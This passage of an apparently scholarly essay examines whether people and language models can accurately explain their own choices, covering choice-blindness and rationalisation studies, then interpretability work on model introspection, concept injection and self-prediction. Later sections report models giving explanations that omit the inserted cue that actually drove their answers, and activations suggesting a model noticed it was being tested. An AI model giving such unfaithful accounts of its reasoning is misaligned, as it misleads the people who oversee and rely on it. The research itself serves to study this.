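Morris suggests testing it on the mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. People usually deny that familiarity has influenced them. Researchers could train them to notice the feeling of familiarity while they judge how much they like something, then ask again whether it influenced them. They could also ask the trained participants to explain a stranger's judgments. If the training had only given them a better theory of how people make these judgments,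 their explanations of the stranger's judgments should improve as much as their explanations of their own.

People may be unable to detect some influences on their judgments by paying attention. A shopper could notice that the last pair of stockings seemed finer without noticing that the same pair would have seemed ordinary on the left.

### Why people did better here than in the earlier experiments

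The people who chose between homes had several advantages over the stocking shoppers. The table listed every attribute separately, they made 100 choices instead of one, and they knew from the start that they should watch how they were choosing. They also answered specific questions immediately afterward. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* adds that people are especially likely to misreport causes that are subtle, surprising or distant in time, and position is at least subtle and surprising. Prompt, specific questions cannot be enough alone, since the stocking shoppers were asked promptly and directly about position and still missed its influence.

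*People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* describes an experiment on whether the strength of internal evidence affects the accuracy of people's reports. Participants attended to one of two objects, such as a face or a spiral, while a computer decoded their choice from their brain activity. They then saw a cue that supposedly indicated their choice but contradicted the decoded choice on a quarter of the trials. Participants who reported correctly after a false cue must have used internal information about their choice, whereas after a true cue they could simply have believed the cue. When the internal evidence was weak, people were more likely to accept the false cue, and they did so with high confidence. The precision formula predicts this result, although here too people were reporting what they had chosen, not why.

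Morris and colleagues worried that repeated, low-stakes choices might push people towards simple strategies that are easy to describe. But people who used several attributes also reported their decision processes accurately, so simple strategies cannot fully explain the result.

The effects of the other differences are conjecture. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes that aren't laid out in a table, but they did not compare the two formats. They also did not vary the number of choices, the delay before the questions, or the instruction to pay attention.

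A later study with a similar design found that people's reports were much less accurate. Farber's undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table* (2026), asked 471 people to make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and then to rank the attributes. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the attribute that had most influenced their choices, compared with about 11 per cent expected from guessing. More than half of the participants followed no strategy that the analysis could identify.

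The small number of choices may partly explain this result, since Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed many more to measure nine weights for each person. But the measurement would have to have been very poor to explain all of it. Suppose that 80 per cent of the participants knew which attribute mattered most to them, and that all errors were spread evenly over the other eight. To produce so few matches, the 27 choices would have to have identified the right attribute for only about 13 per cent of people. Perhaps the choices revealed almost nothing, or people knew much less about their food choices than about their choices of homes. Or perhaps many people have no stable weights for food, in which case they had no correct ranking to give.

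Nobody has yet combined the two kinds of experiment by adding a cause that participants don't suspect to the named ones. Morris and colleagues came close unintentionally. They randomised which home appeared on the left, and excluded people who chose the same side on more than 80 per cent of trials. Some of the remaining participants may still have slightly favoured one side, as the stocking shoppers did. The models had no weight for position, and the questions covered only the attributes and the shortcuts. A participant could therefore have reported all nine weights correctly without knowing that she tended to choose the home on the right.

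## Self-explanations that change the system they describe

Someone in a study who has mostly been picking whichever home appeared on the right may tell the researchers that she chose based on the kitchens. She is wrong about the choices she has just made. But saying so may lead her to think of herself as a person who cares about kitchens, and to look at them first when she next needs somewhere to live. Her explanation will then describe quite well how she chooses.

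### Predictions that come true through action

Such effects are to be expected under active inference, which treats a prediction about one's own behaviour as one of the causes of that behaviour. In a simple movement such as raising an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm while the arm is still hanging down. Signals from the muscles contradict the prediction, and the brain can remove the error by either giving up the prediction or moving the arm.

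Which of these happens depends on precision. Suppose the arm is at 0 degrees and the brain predicts 30. If the brain treats the signals as nine times as precise as the prediction, the formula from the first section gives an estimate of 3 degrees, so the brain has mostly dropped the prediction. If it treats the prediction as nine times as precise as the signals, the estimate is 27 degrees. The signals still differ from the estimate, and reflexes remove the difference by lifting the arm.

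To raise an arm, the brain first estimates that the arm is already raised. This estimate is false until the arm moves, and the brain can keep it only by discounting the evidence against it. The estimate is useful because it causes the movement that makes it true. Metzinger, in *The Problem of Mental Action*, calls this a "functionally adequate form of self-deception". "Self-deception" is a strong word, since the error is confined to the motor system, and a woman about to raise her arm would say, if asked, that it was by her side.

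Raising the arm makes the prediction about its position true, but Metzinger thinks another false belief remains false. The brain represents the goal as valuable in itself, while in his view nothing in the physical world has value except relative to some organism or similar system. An explanation can likewise have one part that later action can make true and another that it can't.

Self-descriptions could affect larger choices by the same route. In Parr and Pezzulo's simulated agent, the higher level's expectations about its own moves make those moves more likely. Suppose the tenant chose her flat for its price but told her friend she chose it for the light. A year later, she is choosing between a cheap, dark flat and a more expensive, bright one. Her other preferences give log-odds of 1 in favour of the cheap flat, or a probability of 0.73 that she chooses it. If her new view of herself adds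 2 to the logarithm of the bright flat's weight, the log-odds fall to −1 and the probability to 0.27. Her answer would then affect a future choice, whereas the simulated agent, on hearing its own answer, changed its beliefs about where it had been.

Thinking is a harder case for the theory because a woman doing a sum in her head, or trying to stay focused on a lemon, has no limb to move. Metzinger proposes that she predicts her own future knowledge, for example that she will soon see the lemon more clearly, and that her brain fulfils the prediction by changing how strongly its regions influence one another. He uses the term "epistemic agent model" for her model of herself as someone who can bring about such knowledge. On his account, mind wandering supplies a stream of half-formed thoughts, and she sometimes takes control of one and pursues it. He leaves open whether the epistemic agent model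 produces this control or merely accompanies it, so his proposal does not establish that expecting to concentrate helps anyone to concentrate.

Metzinger also suggests how people might come to have such a model. Adults tell small children "You could have refrained from doing this!" at an age when, he thinks, the children almost certainly could not. The children learn to predict what adults expect, and come to expect self-control of themselves. Nobody remembers acquiring this belief, because autobiographical memory begins only between the ages of about two and four. He suggests that people's sense of being the ultimate origin of their actions could be a confabulation they learned in this way. But if the expectation also helps children develop self-control, the adults' claim is false at first and becomes true a few years later.

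### Self-description as a commitment

Philosophers reached a similar idea without any theory of the brain. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argues that people usually know what they believe because it is up to them to make up their minds. Someone asked whether she thinks it will rain considers the weather rather than her own mind. She settles what she believes by deciding whether it will rain. Moran contrasts her with a patient who accepts, on her analyst's evidence, that she is angry with a dead parent. The patient may be right, but she knows of her anger as she might know of someone else's, and cannot yet express it as her own attitude.

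Victoria McGeer, in *Is "Self-Knowledge" an Empirical Problem?* (1996), puts more weight on what people do after they speak. She treats saying what one believes or wants as partly like making a promise. A man who says he doesn't mind his wife earning more than he does has given her, and himself, a standard for his behaviour. When he catches himself sulking about it, he can stop. On this view, people's claims about themselves deserve more trust than other people's claims about them, because only they can bring their behaviour into line with the claims. McGeer's later work extends this to everyday psychology in general, which she thinks people use to regulate as well as predict one another.

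Active inference offers a mechanism for such commitments, but it blurs a distinction that matters to Moran. He discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler treats his resolution as a psychological fact and asks what it will probably lead to, he will remember how earlier resolutions ended and expect to give in. If he treats the question as his to decide, that record does not settle it. In active inference, the forecast and the resolution are both expectations about his own behaviour, and either could bring about what he expects. A full account would have to explain what makes one of them a decision. Higher precision is not enough, because a gambler can be very sure that he will relapse.

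Both philosophers mainly discuss attitudes that a person has now or will act on later. When the tenant says "I chose it for the light", she may be committing herself to caring about light. But neither making up her mind nor regulating herself can change why she chose it last month.

### Learning from actions that had no reasons

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people like the tenant often benefit from adopting the reason they gave for a decision, even if it was not the real one. He defines rationalisation as inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made an action sensible, and then adopting them.

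His argument starts from the fact that reasoning is only one influence on behaviour. Instincts, habits and social norms also guide people, without going through beliefs and desires. They tend to guide people well because evolution, reward or culture has shaped them, so they contain information that a person's reasoning may lack. In Fiji, for example, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. Most women avoid these foods simply because of the taboo. A woman who asks herself why may conclude that the foods are dangerous, and then also keep them away from her baby and from sick people.

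Her account of her own behaviour is false, since no belief about danger had kept her from eating seafood, but it has taught her something true about seafood. Cushman accepts this and calls rationalisation a "useful fiction". In his view, people who ask why they did something often work out instead what facts would have made it worth doing. He thinks they do this roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and should learn nothing from actions that were clearly mistakes, such as jumping away from a rubber snake.

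This differs from the psychologist Daryl Bem's older theory of self-perception, in which people infer their attitudes from their behaviour but the attitudes stay the same. Cushman replies that people who have chosen an object also choose it more often afterwards, so more than their opinion of themselves has changed.

The journal published his article with commentaries, many of them critical. Weinberg and Weinberg doubt that the benefits usually outweigh the harms. They imagine a worker who saves little for retirement because she is unknowingly copying older colleagues, who have generous pensions while she does not. If she knew she was copying them, she might notice this difference, but her invented reason keeps her from noticing. They add that modern life includes many decisions that are rare, expensive and slow to show results, for which neither evolution nor habit has prepared people.

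Berthelette and Kalbach object that people can learn little from their habits. A man who switches on the light whenever he enters a room already knows what the switch does. Cushman partly anticipates this objection, pointing out that people can forget the facts behind a habit and still keep it. For example, someone may know that she likes a restaurant but not what she ate there. Thomas and Sarnecka accept that rationalisation can improve decisions but argue that it sometimes does so by making beliefs less accurate.

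In the commentary most directly relevant to self-explanation, Altay and Mercier say they think people rationalise to protect their reputations, and cite evidence that people do so less when nobody else knows what they did. In one study they describe, having to give reasons made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to, in line with what each culture approves of. On this account, people stick to their explanations because others will think less of them if they don't. Altay and Mercier also argue that if rationalisation existed to improve decisions, other animals should do it too. But Cushman cites an experiment in which monkeys' preferences seemed to shift after a choice, which weakens this argument.

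In his reply, Cushman accepts at least two kinds of rationalisation, one that serves a person's image and one that improves her beliefs and desires. Either could change what she does next. Experimenters could separate them by having some people give their reasons aloud and others write theirs down and destroy the paper. If only the first group's later choices shifted, reputation would be the better explanation.

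The size of these effects is also in doubt. Stafford looked up the experiments that Cushman cites and found mostly small changes. In one, people who wrongly believed they had chosen a holiday destination raised their rating of it by about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. In the 1956 study that began this research, the average change was about 0.9 points on an eight-point scale.

### Preferences after a switched choice

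Choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they never made, gives larger effects. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 participants. Each explained six of their 15 choices, three of them after a switch, and rated both faces out of ten after each explanation. Participants then went through all the pairs again without any switches, and finally rated every face on its own.

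The card trick solves a statistical problem that affected most earlier experiments. Researchers used to have people rate some items, choose between two with similar ratings, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rose and the rejected item's fell. But Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that the same thing happens when people choose only after the second rating, so the choice can't have caused it. Ratings are noisy, so someone who prefers one of two items can still give them similar scores the first time. Her second rating and her choice then both reflect that preference. With the card trick, the experimenters determine which face a participant believes she chose, so her belief no longer simply reflects what she already liked.

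About a third of the switches came to light, including those that participants identified only at the end. The results for the six explained pairs were as follows:

| Measure | Ordinary trials | Switched trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same face again | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Chose the same face again, switch unnoticed | – | 43.8% |
| Chose the same face again, switch noticed | – | 82.5% |
| First rating, chosen face minus rejected face | 1.49 | −0.35 |
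| Final rating, chosen face minus rejected face | 1.2 | 0.2 |

"Chosen" here means the face the participant originally pointed to. After an unnoticed switch, participants more often picked the face they had first rejected than the one they had first preferred. The effect in this row is probably inflated, since people may miss switches mainly when they hardly care which face they get. The comparison in the first row includes every switch, so it does not have this problem.

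Participants had looked longer at the face they were handed, so mere exposure could have made them like it more. In a second experiment with another 40 people, Johansson and colleagues had half of them look for ten seconds at faces they had rejected, without pretending that these were the faces they had chosen. These participants chose their original face again 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for those who had been tricked and had explained their choice. Longer viewing therefore does not seem to explain the whole effect. But the difference is barely statistically significant, and the test treats each trial as independent even though every participant contributed several.

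Some participants may also have noticed the switch without reporting it, then made later choices to match what they had said. Johansson and colleagues thought this very unlikely, partly because a study then in preparation had found no extra pupil widening after unreported switches, but the 2025 experiments described earlier did find extra widening. This pretence would explain the repeated choices more easily than the final ratings, because participants rated each face alone and would have had to remember which ones they had claimed to prefer.

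The experiment does not show whether giving reasons for a choice has an effect of its own. Participants who received the wrong face both believed that they had chosen it and gave reasons for choosing it, and Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two. The holiday experiment suggests that the belief alone has some effect. Participants thought they were choosing between destinations that flashed by too fast to see, but the screen had shown only nonsense symbols. Some of their changes in preference were still there three years later.

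Researchers could find out what explaining adds by having some participants give reasons after a switch and others only describe the face for the same length of time. They could also test whether the reasons participants give predict their later choices. If a woman says she chose a face for its dark hair, and giving that explanation changed her preferences, she should afterwards favour dark hair in faces she has never seen.

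### Networks that become easier to predict

In people, it is hard to tell whether a self-description has changed the underlying process or only the choices that researchers happen to observe. Artificial neural networks are easier to examine. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews, and gave some of them the extra task of predicting their own internal activity. Training reduced the total error

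L = w_c L_c + (w_s ÷ n)(â − a)²

Here L_c is the classification error, a is the activity of n units inside the network, and â is the network's prediction of that activity. The weights w_c and w_s determine how much each task matters.

Both â and a depend on the network's connections, so training can reduce the second term by improving the prediction or by changing the activity being predicted. Suppose a unit's activity early in training is sometimes 0 and sometimes 4, and the network always predicts 2, giving a squared error of 4. Training could teach the network to tell the two cases apart, or it could narrow the unit's range to between 1.5 and 2.5, which cuts the error to at most 0.25. Similarly, in active inference, a brain whose arm is not where it predicted can revise the prediction or move the arm.

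Premakumar and colleagues found that networks became simpler when they were also trained to predict themselves. They measured simplicity by how widely the connection strengths in the last layer varied and by an estimate of how many parameters a network effectively uses. They trained each version ten times and removed the self-predicting outputs before measuring. Both measures were lower in the self-predicting networks on all three tasks, and the second generally fell further as self-prediction was given more weight. For digits, they tried four network sizes and five self-prediction weights from 1 to 50. The two smallest networks failed to learn the digits properly at weights of 20 and 50. Otherwise, accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly, except on film reviews, where it rose a little.

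These networks predict states but do not give reasons, and an outside training procedure changed them, whereas a person can hear herself speak and act accordingly. The comparison networks had no second task, so the experiment does not establish that self-prediction in particular simplifies a network. Adding a different task might have the same effect. The experiment does show that a system trained to describe itself correctly can succeed partly by becoming easier to describe. Premakumar and colleagues speculate that this would also make an animal or a person easier for others to predict, and so a better partner.

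### Testing an explanation against earlier behaviour

A self-explanation can therefore predict behaviour well even if it did not depend on the process it was supposed to explain. Suppose experimenters secretly arrange for 50 people to choose a flat for its price and 50 for its light. When asked why they chose it, each person names one of the two reasons at random, so about half are right. If 80 per cent then choose their next flat for the reason they named, a researcher who looks only at the second choice will conclude that people know their own reasons 80 per cent of the time.

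To find out whether an explanation tracks a decision, researchers have to compare it with earlier behaviour. In Carlson, Yu and Crockett's experiment, discussed in the previous section, people's early reports may have matched their later choices partly because they chose in keeping with what they had just said. This is unlikely to explain most of the match, since reports given after choosing were about as accurate.

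Morris and colleagues questioned people only after all 100 choices, so the spoken reports could not have affected those choices. But the researchers had told participants to watch how they were choosing. Someone might have decided after 20 pairs that she was going by size, and then gone by size for the other 80. Her report at the end would be accurate because her own earlier description had helped produce the later choices.

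The same can happen within a single decision. Sievers, another of Cushman's commentators, describes a dieter who tries out excuses *before* he accepts a waiter's offer of bacon on his salad. Simon and Holyoak cite many experiments in which people's view of the considerations shifts towards one option before they decide on it. If the dieter would have refused the bacon without an excuse, the excuse helped cause his order, and he can truthfully mention it afterwards. To test whether he would have refused, an experimenter would have to interfere before he ordered, for example by taking away the excuse.

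## Language models' explanations of their own computations

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Researchers can change one part of its processing more selectively than they could change one part of a person's mind. They can run the model twice on the same input, make the change only in the second run, and compare what it writes. They can also use training to give the model a known cause of its behaviour, then ask it about that cause.

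A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers, and then a probability for every possible next token. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers usually train it further to answer as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training.

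Developers do not build language models with the two-level self-model of predictive processing, in which a higher level predicts a lower level's activity and learns from its prediction errors. Training does correct a language model's predictions, but these are predictions of text. The argument from predictive processing therefore can't show that a language model's self-explanations are reconstructions.

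When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the explanation usually comes from a further computation, which takes in the question, the answer and the request for reasons. Activations from the earlier computation are often still available as a trace of the process, because the model is continuing the same text, but the explanation may not depend on them. The model could produce it from the text alone, as any reader could.

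### A method the model did not use

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the sum's approximate size while a parallel route worked out its last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

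Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing sums. If so, it based its explanation on what it had learned about how people add, without any evidence from its own processing. The model would presumably have described carrying the 1 whatever method it had used, though the researchers did not test this by changing the method.

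The researchers' tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short inputs, so it could have missed a step. They checked some of their other tracings by changing the model's internal representations. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first represented Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Such checks are good evidence that the steps the researchers found are real causes, but cannot rule out other causes.

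### When a report counts as introspective

A model that explains its arithmetic wrongly might still report other things correctly, so researchers need a criterion for which reports count as introspective. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that an introspective report must accurately describe an internal state or mechanism of the model and be linked to it by a causal process.

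Comșa and Shanahan apply it to two examples from Google's Gemini models. In the first, a model wrote a short poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. They conclude that the model was imitating the way human writers talk about their work.

The second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The model cannot read the setting directly. When the researchers set it low and asked the model to estimate it, the model noted that its replies had been consistent and unadventurous, and correctly answered that the temperature was low. The researchers count this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting affected the text, which in turn affected the report. The method can fail. In another example, the model ran at a high temperature and denied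 having such a setting.

This criterion requires accuracy and tracking but not privileged access, because anyone who read the model's replies could have made the same estimate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a stricter standard. The report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes, through a process inside the model and not through text it has already written. The model must also represent the fact about its state before putting it into words. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence on this last requirement. For example, a model that researchers have stimulated so that it tends to say "love" may complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without recognising anything about itself.

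### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have privileged access to their own dispositions, meaning how they would respond in a given situation. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its reply would be if it were given the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They checked its prediction by giving it the actual question in a separate conversation.

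Untrained models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent after it was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.

To compare self-prediction with prediction by an observer, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson's observers had not studied their subjects in this way. Even with this training, the other models predicted each model less accurately than it predicted itself. For instance, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model.

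In a second experiment, the researchers changed a model's behaviour by training it further on another model's answers, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then followed its new behaviour, as they should if they track how the model responds.

A model could do all this by internally working out its reply and then reading off the second character, much as a person can predict a decision by making it in imagination. Binder and colleagues mention this possibility. Such a model could predict well what it would do but might not know why. Models also did badly at predicting features of long replies, such as stories, and the training did not carry over to related tasks involving self-awareness.

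The advantage may not be specific to the self. Lindsey reports that Song and colleagues found models were better at predicting models more like themselves, with no further advantage for predicting themselves. On this view, a model predicts itself well because nothing resembles it more closely. A sufficiently similar model could do nearly as well, just as a woman might predict her twin's choices by imagining her own.

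### Reporting instilled preferences

Plunkett and colleagues came closer to testing reports of reasons. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice, such as "Macbeth" choosing between flats or "Thor" between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights.

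The models next made 50 new choices for each character, from which the researchers estimated the weights they were actually using. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. These were the correlations with the estimated weights:

| Source of the reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
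| Model after it learned the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after practice in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the models practised on half the characters and the researchers tested them on the other half. The practice also improved their reports of preferences they already had.

Because the researchers chose the weights at random, the models cannot have based their reports on common sense about what people like in a flat. Different weights would have led to different reports, so the reports reflected the instilled preferences, though imperfectly.

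The comparison with the original models does not establish privileged access, because those models had never seen the characters' choices. A fairer comparison would be with an observer that studied the same 50 choices before estimating the weights. The reports may also have relied on something the models learned alongside the preferences. Training on choices that favour high ceilings could teach a model both to choose high ceilings for Macbeth and to describe him as someone who likes them. Its reports and choices would then agree because the training produced both. Researchers could test this by intervening inside the trained model to alter the weights it uses in choosing, then checking whether its reports change too.

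The weights are causes, since they affect which option a model chooses. But the reports described how a model chooses in general, not why it made any particular choice, as in the study of people choosing homes.

Models' reports of their broader dispositions have been less accurate. *The Personality Illusion* compared 18 models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour on tasks drawn from psychology. The traits they reported rarely predicted what they did. Prompts that gave a model a personality changed its description of itself much more than its behaviour. The difference from Plunkett's result may be partly due to the questions asked. The weight a model gives to ceiling height can be used to make definite predictions about its choices between flats, but a trait such as agreeableness doesn't predict any particular choice.

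### Detecting an inserted concept

Lindsey's main experiments concern a model's reports of its own states. To get a pattern that represented dust, for example, he recorded the model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its processing, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

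A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it could not have noticed the word in its own output. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. When Lindsey injected nothing, Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to notice a thought in none of 100 trials, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often.

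After Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) reported these results, other researchers repeated the experiment on models whose internals are openly available. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected 3.6 to 53.9 per cent of the injections but correctly named the concept in only 1.3 to 13.9 per cent. There were no false alarms, but only 30 trials had no injection.

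When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" three quarters of the time. "Apple" was also the most common wrong answer from the other model, Llama 3.1 405B. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong answers should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald also found that the models named the correct concept much less often when the injection stopped before the reply began. They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without identifying it, and that they name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it.

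Some of the apparent detections came from a tendency to say yes. Injection at one of the layers that worked best led Qwen to claim in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as if it had hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in its own processing even more often, so this tendency explains only part of the effect.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly in 75 per cent of trials in one condition. When the prompt also included a document favourable to introspection, accuracy fell to 38 per cent, mainly because the model claimed to detect an injection in 97 per cent of the trials that had none. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, report no false alarms across a range of prompts. Differences between models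 or prompts may explain the disagreement, which is a reason not to generalise from any one of these experiments.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, an injection always makes the model's state unusual, so a model could answer correctly by detecting anything odd. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without changing its activations. Four openly available models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two. This suggests that the models' reports respond to something in their state but don't reliably identify it as an injection.

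Singh and colleagues found a different problem in experiments where models learn to predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers, which served as an observer control, predicted the labels as well as the models did, even though they received only the representation of the input words before the model had processed them. Predicting the labels therefore did not require access to the activations, although it had seemed to.

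Researchers can also remove parts of a model to see which ones its reports depend on. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Gemma 3 12B gave the correct position of an injected concept 84 per cent of the time for one set of concepts. Removing the two most important components reduced its accuracy to 28 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing ten components reduced accuracy only from 69 to 55 per cent. Gemma's reports therefore depended heavily on a few components, while Llama's seem to have depended on a more widespread mechanism or on parts the researchers did not remove.

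### Accepting a word it had not chosen

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick with the photographs. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the model's reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually answered that the word was an accident.

He then injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the reply. The model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of bread. The effect was greater than when he injected the pattern for a different word, and it did not occur when he injected "bread" only after the reply.

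This is good evidence that the model's report of its intention depended on what it had computed before the reply as well as on the text. A reader of the conversation would have seen the same words whether or not Lindsey had injected anything, so the model was using information that the reader lacked. The reason it gave for the intention was still a confabulation, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

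### Causes that an explanation leaves out

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied explanations of particular answers. Language models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions twice, once as written and once after a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models chose that option about 22 per cent of the time without the sentence and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it. If the sentence never made a model reject an option it would otherwise have chosen, it caused about three quarters of the answers that matched the expert's supposed choice when the sentence was present.

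The models then had to explain their answers. Three of the four attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent. The sentence about the expert was still available to the models when they wrote their explanations, much as "ocean–moon" was available to the students who remembered it but did not mention it.

Eftekharizadeh argues that these explanations alone cannot show why they don't mention the expert. The computation that produces the explanation may not use the information about the expert, or it may use it without mentioning it. For instance, a model that has followed an expert might defend its answer more confidently. Its explanation would then reflect the real cause of the answer without naming it, and a reader could not tell this from a single explanation.

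To decide between these possibilities, researchers have to intervene in the computation that produces the explanation. Finding information about the expert among its activations is not enough, since the sentence is part of the input and the model may represent it without using it. It is also not enough to copy activations from the answering computation into the explaining one and observe a change, because any foreign activations might cause a disturbance. Eftekharizadeh therefore compares each intervention with a matched one that carries no information about which option the expert chose:

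specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched intervention

In one model, a pattern of activations predicted the expert's choice with an R² of 0.95 (1 is perfect). Altering this pattern changed the probabilities of the explanation's next word much more than a random pattern with similar statistical properties did. But when the record of the expert's choices was scrambled, the same procedure produced a pattern with 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Most of the effect that seemed to show the model using the expert's choice therefore did not depend on what the expert had chosen.

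None of the results from the three main models passed its control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the two interventions had altered its activations by unequal amounts. In the comparison, the model's answer was fixed at (B), so changing the expert's choice from (B) to (C) also made the expert disagree with the answer, and the model may have responded to that disagreement. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments did not establish any use of the real cause, since the cause could have influenced the explanation through a route they did not examine. The three main models have only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

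### Putting an internal state into words

A more ambitious approach is to translate a model's activations into English. A natural-language autoencoder does this with two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a few short phrases, and the other predicts the activation from those phrases. Training rewards both copies when the prediction is close to the original activation.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can pass this test without being true if it contains enough information to pick out the right activation, as a cloakroom ticket picks out a coat without describing it. For several Claude models, the recovered activations account for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. This figure measures how closely the recovered activations match the originals, so it does not establish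 that the descriptions correctly state what the activations do.

In one case, the phrases suggested that a model believed it was being tested. The developers found that the phrases changed as expected when they made prompts more realistic or intervened on the model's activations. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations might represent only that a prompt looks artificial or has the format of a standard test. Those features would have varied in the same way even if the model had no belief about being tested.

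Interventions can provide better evidence. In another case, the phrases indicated that a model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the phrases, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's processing. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the activations affected the choice of word. But Šekrst and Geld point out, about a similar case, that adding such a difference may work like adding an instruction to the prompt. If so, the result doesn't show whether the original state was a plan, a belief or just a tendency to produce a certain word.

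### A character and a predictor

An informal hypothesis from AI safety research may account for why a model's explanations can sound human yet misdescribe its methods. It divides an assistant model into three layers. The surface layer consists of almost automatic responses to particular words or situations. Beneath it is a character, a stable pattern of attitudes and ways of speaking that makes some replies much more likely than others. The deepest layer learned to predict enormous amounts of text, and it models both the user and the character.

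On this view, the predictive layer does the computing, but the explanation is in the character's voice. This reverses the arrangement in predictive processing, because the lowest layer here predicts what the character would say. A helpful assistant who had just added 36 and 59 would probably mention carrying the 1, so the model writes that.

Some evidence fits this picture. Personality prompts changed what models said about themselves more than how they behaved. Macar and colleagues found that models detected injections best when responding as the assistant they were post-trained to be, and Lindsey found that models without post-training could not reliably tell injections from ordinary trials. But these results also fit the simpler idea that post-training teaches models how to answer questions about themselves. The hypothesis came mainly from long conversations with models, and its proposer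 offers it as a rough psychological sketch that does not match the network in detail.

The character's explanations could also depend on the computation. The predictive layer could use its own earlier activations to predict what the character would say, as the experiment with "bread" suggests it sometimes does. To test how far this goes, researchers could have a model add the same numbers while playing a schoolteacher and then a shopkeeper who always rounds up first, and trace the computation each time. If the two characters described different methods even though the model had added the numbers in the same way, the explanations would depend on the character rather than the computation.
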